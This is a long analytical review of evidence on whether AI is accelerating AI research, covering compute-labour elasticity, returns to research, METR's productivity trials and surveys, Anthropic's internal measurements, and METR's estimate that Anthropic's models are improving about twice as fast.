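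Neither version is clearly better. The first uses better data, but adding the size of training runs to the equation completely changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if that version were correct. The second has a serious flaw in its data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. That assumption makes the number of full-scale experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the estimate badly wrong.

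The one-third figure is also doubtful. It comes from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, but Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs 10%. An error in the ratio wouldn't affect the first estimate if the ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

Whitfill and Wu report qualitatively similar results in every variation they tried, but when they changed how they calculated the price of compute, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive in their review, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

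The enormous growth in compute per researcher since 2014 is some indirect evidence against a very low elasticity. If companies needed compute and researchers in nearly fixed proportions, most of those chips should have been useless by now for lack of people. This argument works only if raw compute is the right input. The number of full-scale experiments per researcher may have changed much less.

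A small survey that Kokotajlo and Lifland cite asked five current and former employees of leading AI companies to imagine 30 AI copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. Their estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from 1.5 to 20 and averaged about 5. If algorithms supply half of progress, that average implies that they would improve about 9 times as fast with 900 times the labour. Cobb-Douglas with equal weights would give 30, and an elasticity of 0.83 would give about 10. Five guesses are too few to be conclusive, and some of the shortfall might come from copies duplicating each other's work rather than from a shortage of chips. Still, the respondents on average did not expect a ceiling of 2, or that extra labour could easily make up for limited compute.

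Small experiments might ease the compute bottleneck. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson note in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. They argue that AI researchers could also stop an experiment as soon as the result is clear, and turn to methods that need little compute, such as better prompting. But predicting how a known method will perform at a larger scale is easier than discovering a new one that works only at that scale.

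Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment that could measure the elasticity directly, in which a company gives its teams random amounts of labour and compute. This would be expensive. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Whether the speed-up grows or fades

Cotra warns in a subtitle that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on the returns to research, r. The standard equation, from the economist Charles Jones, is the one in GATE with research effort in place of money. Its two exponents are λ, which measures how much extra effort helps, and φ, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and r = λ/φ. If r is 2, software efficiency doubles twice each time cumulative research effort doubles.

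Eth and Davidson explain the consequences with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double software efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. The doublings would keep getting faster, and an infinite number of them would fit into eight months if there were no physical limits. The first case corresponds to an r of about 0.6 and the second to an r of about 1.7.

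Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. If software is already doubling every month when AI takes over the research, an r of 0.7 makes each doubling take 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. For people worried about the months right after full automation, the size of the first jump can matter more than r.

The toy model has no experiments in it. Once the need for compute comes in, the condition for runaway progress at fixed compute depends on the elasticity, as Whitfill and Wu show:

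- If σ is above 1, r has to be greater than 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, (1 − γ) × r has to be greater than 1. With equal weights, r must exceed 2.
- If σ is below 1, no positive value of r is enough. Ideas would have to get easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

In the last case, research can still speed up a lot for a while, because an elasticity of 0.83 puts the ceiling far above the starting speed.

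### How researchers estimate r

When progress is steady, the Jones equation implies that r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho applied this framework to several kinds of software, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises the results. They had the best data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test each proposed change and record how much it improves play. The researchers converted these improvements into equivalent increases in computing time and used the number of tests to measure effort. This gave an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be slightly above 1.

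They also studied four other fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and two kinds of problem-solving software. For each, they had only one average growth rate for efficiency, and they measured effort by the number of authors publishing papers. All four median estimates were above 1, but none significantly. The median for computer vision was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4.

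Eth and Davidson adjust these figures by judgement. They raise them by up to a factor of two because better training methods combine with other improvements, such as better ways of using a finished model. They raise them by perhaps another factor of two because some software progress lets AI do new things instead of doing old things more efficiently. This gives a range of about 1 to 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains all happened while researchers had growing amounts of compute.

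That last reduction is where Ho and Whitfill disagree most. Halving r is what a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights would imply. With their estimate that compute has two-thirds of the weight, r falls to a third of its original value, and all their central estimates drop below 1. (Their own calculation for OpenAI, from the growth of its staff, its compute and algorithmic efficiency, gives about 0.96 before this reduction and about 0.3 after it.)

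They also criticize the data behind everyone's estimates, including their own. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a part of the transformer's design that came largely from computer vision. Counting only one company's staff and chips misses academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, so the true r may be higher. And Jones wrote the equation for whole economies, where research inputs grow by a few per cent a year, and nobody has tested it in a field where they grow a thousandfold in a few years.

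Kokotajlo and Lifland's much higher value of about 4 partly reflects a different way of measuring progress. Most estimates measure how much less compute today's algorithms need to match an old system. Kokotajlo and Lifland would also consider how much more compute the old algorithms would need to match today's systems, which might be vastly more, if they could match them at all. They are right that the usual estimates leave this out, but it's hard to measure, because nobody can afford to train a ten-year-old design until it matches a current model.

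### What r implies for the present

The value of r also affects the third step of Cotra's calculation. Suppose that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, r is 1, and AI makes them improve 2.5 times as fast. With equal weights, this requires a labour uplift of about 6 at the start. After three months, algorithms are 1.5 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, so the next improvement takes 1.5 times the effort and the required uplift rises to 14. After six months it is 32. If r were 4, the uplift required after six months would be only about 9. Cotra's estimate of 10 therefore looks low for a sudden acceleration that has lasted several months, unless r is high or extra compute has contributed.

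Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already speeds up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without growth in staff or compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. They estimate that a one-point gain requires algorithms about 15% more efficient. If r is 1, that efficiency gain requires about 15% more research effort, so the acceleration can sustain itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

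The estimate of the actual gain compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. A survey of Anthropic's staff suggested that AI had made them four times as productive over that period. Even if that is right, the gain would be only about 9% per point. Research effort would grow less than fourfold, because it also depends on compute. If labour and compute have equal weights, effort would only double, which is about 4% per point.

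They conclude that progress probably isn't self-sustaining yet, though they expect the gain per point to be rising. This conclusion depends on r, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seemed to triple each year. If r were 2, the threshold would be about 8% per point, and the 9% estimate would already exceed it.

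## Whether AI is already making researchers faster

Every calculation of this kind needs a figure for researcher uplift. The fourfold gain at Anthropic is only an estimate from a staff poll, and Cunningham and colleagues themselves think it is probably too high. The better-controlled evidence is older and comes from people outside the AI companies.

"Four times as productive" can also mean several things. Redwood Research defines a serial uplift of 4 as AI helping a company as much as if its staff worked four times as fast at everything. A parallel uplift of 4 means that AI helps as much as quadrupling the staff, which is a smaller gain. Some people may mean that last week's work would have taken them four weeks without AI. Forecasters need the serial figure to estimate a research speed-up, but it is hard to measure directly.

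### METR's trial of early 2025

The best-controlled evidence is a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, and paid them $150 an hour. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had over a million lines of code. Each programmer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

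The programmers had to define each task before the coin toss. This matters because AI can make code longer without making it do more, and people who use AI may split one job into several. Earlier field studies measured productivity by lines of code or number of submissions, so either change would have looked like a gain.

Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38% on average.

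The programmers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest, and their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged how AI would affect their speed. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best, where an assistant could help least.

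The slowdown finding is now out of date because the models were far weaker than today's. Even then, Becker and colleagues warned that AI might well help on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The gap between participants' perceived and measured speed is still relevant, because much of the later evidence depends on what people believe about their own speed.

### Why the follow-up trial underestimates AI's help

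In August 2025 METR started a larger trial with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

Both figures are probably too low, because some people refused to join and 30% to 50% of those who did join told METR that they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another didn't finish any of the tasks assigned by coin toss to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

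The measured uplift can depend heavily on which tasks a programmer submits to a trial. In an invented example, a programmer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10% of the time, and two tasks that each take 20 hours by hand or 2 hours with AI. AI cuts the total time for all ten tasks from 56 hours to about 18, an uplift of about 3. If the programmer submits only the eight small tasks, the measured uplift is 1.1.

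*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, but 12% on the tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So AI probably helped even more with the tasks they kept out of the trial.

Timing had also become unreliable, because some programmers started an AI agent on one task, worked on another while they waited, and found it hard to say how long either had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed programmers up materially, but that trials of this design can no longer measure by how much.

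METR has considered giving everyone the same tasks, which would stop people from choosing ones that suit the AI. But set tasks are often unrealistic. In one earlier experiment that found a 56% speed-up, programmers were asked to write a very basic web server, which is probably similar to a lot of the code that models learn from.

### Gains in speed and gains in value

The uplift of 3 in the invented example could also be misleading, because without AI the programmer might never have spent 40 hours on the two big tasks.

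METR tried to separate gains in speed from gains in value in a survey run between February and April 2026 and published in May. The 349 technical workers surveyed included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. METR asked them how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI and, in three ways, how much more valuable AI had made their work. In one version of the value question, they estimated how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

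The median gain in speed was 3. The median gain in value was between 1.4 and 2, depending on the wording.

Low-value work explains much of the difference between the gain in speed and the gain in value. METR gives the example of someone who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to make a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. AI doesn't speed up the other 36 hours of work. Doing everything without AI would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the person worked 3.9 times as fast. But if the website is worth only as much as an ordinary 8-hour day's work, the person produced 44 hours' worth of value in 40 hours, or 1.1 times as much as without AI.

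Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic says this kind of work wouldn't have happened without AI, so the fixes shouldn't be counted as four years of saved labour.

The same problem affects some of the survey questions that *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al.) suggests for AI companies, such as how many hours a week AI saves on a task. Staff could report very large savings on a task they would mostly have skipped without AI.

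Questions about value are an improvement, but the answers are still opinions. METR meant two of its three questions to be equivalent, but people answered them noticeably differently. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and they may have had unusual views on AI. METR also looked into seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect the work of two of them and is confident that both exaggerated.

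Respondents recalled a gain in value of 1.3 for March 2025. Around that time, the programmers in METR's trial believed that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. The two groups did different work, so the 1.3 could be right, but the survey's respondents would also have reported a gain like this if they had made the same mistake. On the same question, they estimated 2 for March 2026 and predicted 2.5 for March 2027.

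### What eight times as much code is worth

Uplift can be estimated from records of output, which don't depend on anyone's memory. In a July 2026 note, Kwa inferred an uplift of more than 2x from the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output since 2021–2024.

In Kwa's model, researchers divide their time between coding and everything else, such as thinking, writing and meetings. With a Cobb-Douglas function, the serial uplift is:

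uplift = M<sup>β</sup>

M is the factor by which code output increased, and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before they had AI. If M is 8 and β is 0.5, the uplift is 2.8. This assumes that AI helps only with coding, that the new code is as concise and useful as the old, and that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research.

The estimated uplift hardly depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. If code is a poor substitute, with an elasticity of 0.5, researchers would spend much less of their time coding. They must then be coding about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code, and they can put the time they save into other work, which gives an uplift of 2.75. With an elasticity of 2, they would spend most of their time coding and need to be only about 5 times as fast, which gives an uplift of 2.91. The faster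 coding in the first case almost offsets the poorer substitution, but only because the increase in code happens to be close to eightfold.

The share of time spent on coding matters far more. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people found reasonable, but is quite unsure about it. The same formula gives an uplift of 1.9 at 30% and 4.3 at 70%.

The assumption about code quality is the most doubtful. AI often writes more lines than a person would to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, though that estimate comes from only ten people. AI also makes it easy to write code that is barely worth having. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one check. People may also write more code just because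 it has become more fun.

The table shows what happens to the uplift under less generous assumptions, with β kept at 0.5.

| Assumption about the new code | Increase in code after correction | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| As concise and useful as the old code | 8 | 2.8 |
| AI helps less with high-stakes code | 8 | 2.3–2.7 |
| AI helps less with high-stakes code, and the code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be | 4.4 | 1.8–2.1 |
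| The code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and about half of it has very little value | about 2.5 | 1.6 |

The figures for the increase in the last row come from Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR. Rush finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa concludes too much from a single measure. Putting Rush's 2.5 into Kwa's formula gives the 1.6.

Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. One argument for it is the timing of the increase in output per person, which was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and then rose to 5.8 and 8 times in the next two quarters. Newer models don't seem much wordier, so longer code can't explain most of that rise. Much of the extra code could still have been of little use. Kwa also points out that AI probably helps with work besides coding. If it made that work 1.3 times as fast, the first row of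 the table would be 3.2 instead of 2.8.

Anthropic's figure covers everyone who contributes code, including people who aren't researchers. If the increase came mostly from staff who build products for customers, it would be weaker evidence that AI is making researchers faster, even if the code was good.

### What Anthropic reports about its own work

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few per cent before February 2025. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share was above 90% by November. This figure counts only lines of code, so 90% doesn't mean that AI makes engineers ten times as productive. It doesn't account for the time engineers spend deciding what to build and checking Claude's code, or for whether anyone would have written that code by hand. It also can't rise above 100%, so it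 will soon stop changing much even if Claude keeps getting better.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers more than coding. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and documents for July and sorted them into 378 detailed categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude investigated how the company did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's part in it from level 0, no AI, to level 5, no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of the work under close human direction. At level 4, AI leads, doing most of the work from a general instruction while people supervise.

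In August Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

These levels describe who directs the work, and AI could lead a task without finishing it any sooner than a person would. The rise from 1% to 26% may also make the change look more sudden than it was. If a lot of work was already near the top of level 3 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved it all to level 4 within a few months. A model that rates tasks from written records can also easily miss decisions made in conversation. Pistillo and colleagues point out that an average can hide a few lines of research in which AI already leads every task.

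OpenAI has reported that in November 2026 its research organisation used 5.7 days of agent work for each day of human work. This measures effort, and an agent can spend a day on something that fails. The share of OpenAI's research compute that goes to its own coding agents is better evidence, because the company could have used those chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that this share grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026, which suggests that OpenAI finds the agents much more valuable than it used to. But a share can grow a hundredfold by going from 0.1% to 10%, and the growth alone doesn't show how much faster anyone works.

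The poll behind the fourfold figure is Anthropic's only direct estimate of uplift. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, its new model, than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The estimate was supposed to cover the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most low-value extra work. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think of their current tasks instead, and so overestimate the gain. Anthropic also expects the true figure was somewhat lower, since many people may not have thought carefully about the question.

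Redwood Research estimated the serial uplift at about 1.55, with low confidence. It also thought that Anthropic employees who had considered the question in detail would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

### Which figures can support an estimate

The share of code, the 26% figure and OpenAI's agent workdays cannot be converted into a research speed-up, even with corrections, because none of them includes a comparison with what people would have achieved without AI. They are useful for seeing which parts of the work still need people.

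The trials do make that comparison, but with older models and with programmers who don't work at AI companies. The trials are now most useful for correcting other estimates. In early 2025 the programmers believed AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but it made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated its effect by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff did the same, their estimate of 4 should be 2.7. This correction is rough because it comes from 16 people, more than half of whom had never used Cursor before.

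Code output suggests an uplift between 1.6, which reflects Rush's doubts, and 2.5, which is Kwa's central estimate. METR's survey puts the gain in value at a factor of 1.4 to 2, though most respondents had no access to Anthropic's strongest model. Most of this evidence is consistent with an uplift of 1.5 to 2.7 at Anthropic in spring 2026. With that uplift, algorithms would have improved 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast as without AI if labour and compute have equal weights, or 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast if compute has two-thirds of the weight.

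Both ranges rely on someone's judgement of how much of the extra work was worth doing. METR recommends that AI companies ask managers, who already have to decide what their teams' work is worth. It has also considered asking people how much money they would accept to give up AI for a month, then taking it away from some of them. In the survey, where nobody risked losing anything, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI.

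Uplift estimates from the spring may be too low for the autumn. Cotra calculates that the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic in November implies an uplift of 4x to 9x. Either uplift rose sharply in about half a year, or something other than AI's help explains part of the faster pace.

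## Whether capabilities are improving faster, and how much of that is due to AI

METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. It measured the pace with a capability index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number for each model. It then judged how much of the faster pace was due to AI's help, and that judgement is far harder to check than the measurement.

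### How test scores become a rate of progress

A single benchmark can't track AI progress for long, because early models all score near zero on a hard test and a few years later every new model scores near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks by jointly estimating each model's ability and each test's difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) describes the method, which uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing.

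Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the equation for a closely related index of mathematical ability:

probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>)

θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. If a is 1, a model one unit better has a 73% chance, and a model two units better has an 88% chance.

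This lets us compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an older model gets 50% on an easy test and 12% on a hard one. The hard test is then two units harder. If a newer model takes only the hard test and gets 50%, it is two units better than the older model and would probably get about 88% on the easy test. The index does this for many models and benchmarks at once. Its units are arbitrary, and on its scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

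Anthropic fits its own version, called AECI, which adds the company's internal benchmarks to public ones, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

The fit doesn't use dates, so the method doesn't force scores to rise steadily. A steady rise is still reasonable to expect, because the best score rises in a straight line if effective compute grows by the same factor every year and each doubling adds the same number of points. If each doubling still adds the same number of points, a steeper line means that effective compute is doubling more often.

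Anthropic fitted a line like this to eight of its leading models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, and got a slope of 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, which means it reached that score about five months earlier than the line predicted. This could be an outlier or the start of a steeper trend, and it takes several later models to tell which.

All this assumes that a point represents the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale, which Lewis denies. If gaining a point near 155 takes less real improvement than gaining one near 135, steady progress will look like an acceleration. A long linear trend in past scores gives some reassurance that points are equal, but only over the part of the scale it covers.

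### The acceleration of 2024

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether a straight line still described progress best. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date.

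A flexible curve can always fit past data, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, tested it mainly on the next six months of data, then added another data point and repeated this.

Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. Two straight lines described the trend best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Reasoning models started with a jump in scores and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise rate.

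Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) started rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024.

The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions companies had not been training models for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone unnoticed. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, so companies can train models by trial and error on huge numbers of problems. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up.

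The change in 2024 can be explained without assuming that AI sped up research. Companies had found a new way to train models and were also letting them use more compute for each answer. AI was very unlikely to be doing much of the research then, since even in early 2025 it slowed down the programmers in METR's trial. So a new idea can nearly double the pace of the index while people do almost all the work. If the pace doubles again, researchers have to rule out another such idea before crediting AI.

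### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

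METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method matters as much as the noise in the data. METR's overall judgement was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising.

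The estimate depends partly on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could also fit a one-time jump at Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old pace. Including the internal models rules this out and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Internal models belong in a measure of how fast the company is improving, but all the models need to be dated the same way. If older models are dated by their release and newer ones by the end of their training, the trend will look steeper than it is.

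When METR included models from all developers, progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look too fast, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The result depends heavily on the earlier rate. If Anthropic's index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, the acceleration is 1.9, but if the earlier rate was really 13.5, the acceleration is 1.4.

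METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence on this and that Anthropic's staff disagreed. METR thought other causes had probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025, but it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them. AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although some researchers saw "signs of life".

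In informal polls on the company's Slack chat, some staff reported working up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these polls little weight because people had answered with an emoji, without much thought.

Outsiders can't check how METR got from this evidence to 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic did so because the material could speed up other developers. The material METR saw but couldn't describe included estimates of algorithmic progress, some intermediate measures and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided compute between safety and capabilities work, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

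The redactions don't suggest that the 80% figure is too high or too low. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, and it disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, the figure is the opinion of a few well-informed people, some of whom may want access to Anthropic again. Readers can trust it as much as other expert estimates, but less than a measurement.

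### From an acceleration of 2 to a speed-up of 1.7

An acceleration of 2 does not mean that AI has doubled the speed of progress, because some of the change would have happened anyway. Set the earlier pace at 1. The present pace is 2, so there is an extra 1, and AI accounts for 0.8 of it. Without AI's help the pace would be 1.2. AI's help therefore makes overall progress 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7 times as fast. In general, for an acceleration A and an AI share s:

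speed-up = A ÷ (1 + (1 − s) × (A − 1))

| Acceleration | Speed-up if AI's share is 50% | If it is 80% | If it is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3 |

Every row is consistent with something METR reported, which gives an idea of how loose the 1.7 is. (The phrase "80% of the acceleration" is also slightly ambiguous. If it means that AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to 1.8, the speed-up is 1.8.)

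The 1.7 applies to all progress, including progress from bigger training runs. A research speed-up covers only software, so it has to be larger. Suppose software and training compute each supplied half of the earlier pace, and training compute has kept growing as before. Software then contributes 1.5 of today's pace of 2, and would contribute 0.7 without AI's help, so the research speed-up is 1.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.1. If software supplied 80% of the earlier pace, the speed-up is 1.8. The labour uplift behind either figure would be larger again.

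### Twice as fast as when?

METR's baseline starts in March 2024, almost exactly when the ECI began rising 90% faster, according to Epoch AI. So METR compared the present with a period when progress was already faster than before. If Anthropic's progress before 2024 matched the industry's, its present pace would be about 3.8 times its pace in 2022 and 2023.

Changing the baseline in this way also changes AI's share, even though AI helps just as much. Measured from the older rate, the pace without AI's help is 1.2 × 1.9, or about 2.3, and the actual pace is 3.8. AI then accounts for 1.5 of the extra 2.8, which is 54% instead of 80%. Reasoning models and other human discoveries account for the rest. But the speed-up from AI, 3.8 ÷ 2.3, is still about 1.7. People who quote different percentages for AI's share may agree about the speed-up, so the ratio is better for comparing their views.

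The ratio depends on whether AI was already helping during the baseline period. METR's 80% covers only the extra progress since then, so the calculation assumes AI gave no help in 2024 and 2025. If AI was already making progress 10% faster, the pace without any AI would be 1.2 ÷ 1.1, or 1.09, and the full speed-up would be about 1.8.

An unusually slow baseline would instead inflate the estimate. A slow period is easy to mistake for the normal pace when a trend line is fitted to only a handful of models. METR lists this among the reasons its estimate could be too high, along with benchmarks on which Anthropic's newest models already score close to the maximum and models that have learned to do well on the tests in particular.

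### Training compute and the normal pace of algorithms

Bigger training runs are the most obvious rival explanation, but there is fairly good evidence against it. METR saw Anthropic's figures, and Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, adds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithms have been the main source of growth in capability in recent years. Kaplan also reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training. Outside estimates of training compute had usually been too high.

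Kaplan's claim compares algorithms with chips. It doesn't separate what researchers found alone from what they found with AI, so the better algorithms could still have come from people. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so chips may matter a great deal because experiments need them, even if the final training runs use a modest amount of compute.

The same post includes Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. OpenAI had released a similar record a month earlier. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve problems. So if loss keeps falling at its old rate while the index rises twice as fast, the improvement must come mostly from the later stage, as it seems to have in 2024.

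How much faster algorithms must be improving to explain METR's acceleration depends on how fast they normally improve. Ho and colleagues put the normal gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds only about 1.6-fold a year for NanoGPT, a small open language model, with the amount of data and the size of the model held fixed. Suppose training compute triples every year. To double the growth rate of effective compute, algorithms would have to improve 2.6 times as fast as normal if the normal gain is sixfold, and 4.3 times as fast if it is 1.6-fold. The lower figure therefore makes it harder to attribute METR's acceleration to better algorithms. But it leaves out gains from better data and from methods that help only in large models, and these gains are probably a big part of what a company like Anthropic works on.

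Methods like the transformer, which save more compute in larger training runs, can also exaggerate algorithmic progress. Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical company that trains a model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2026. Its old methods would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations to match the new model, so the new methods seem more than three times as efficient. At the 2025 scale, however, they are only 2.5 times as efficient. This bias can't explain much of the acceleration at Anthropic if training compute grew no faster than before, since it would have inflated the earlier figures about as much as the later ones.

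### What people and agents added to NanoGPT

The NanoGPT speedrun provides a rare public record of who found which improvement. Contestants try to train a small model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

Only four records are credited to an AI agent, each jointly with a person, and none of them introduced a deep new idea. One agent rewrote a piece of low-level code to use memory better. Another found that one of the program's settings had no effect, a mistake people had missed for months. By contrast, a human contributor invented Muon, a training method that Chinese companies later used in some of their largest models.

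This looks like evidence that AI had added little by spring 2026, but most of the speed-up in the contest came from shallow ideas. Small and moderate improvements multiply to a speed-up of about 21 times, and the deeper ones to about 1.5 times. An AI that found only shallow improvements, but found them quickly, might therefore speed up this kind of work a lot.

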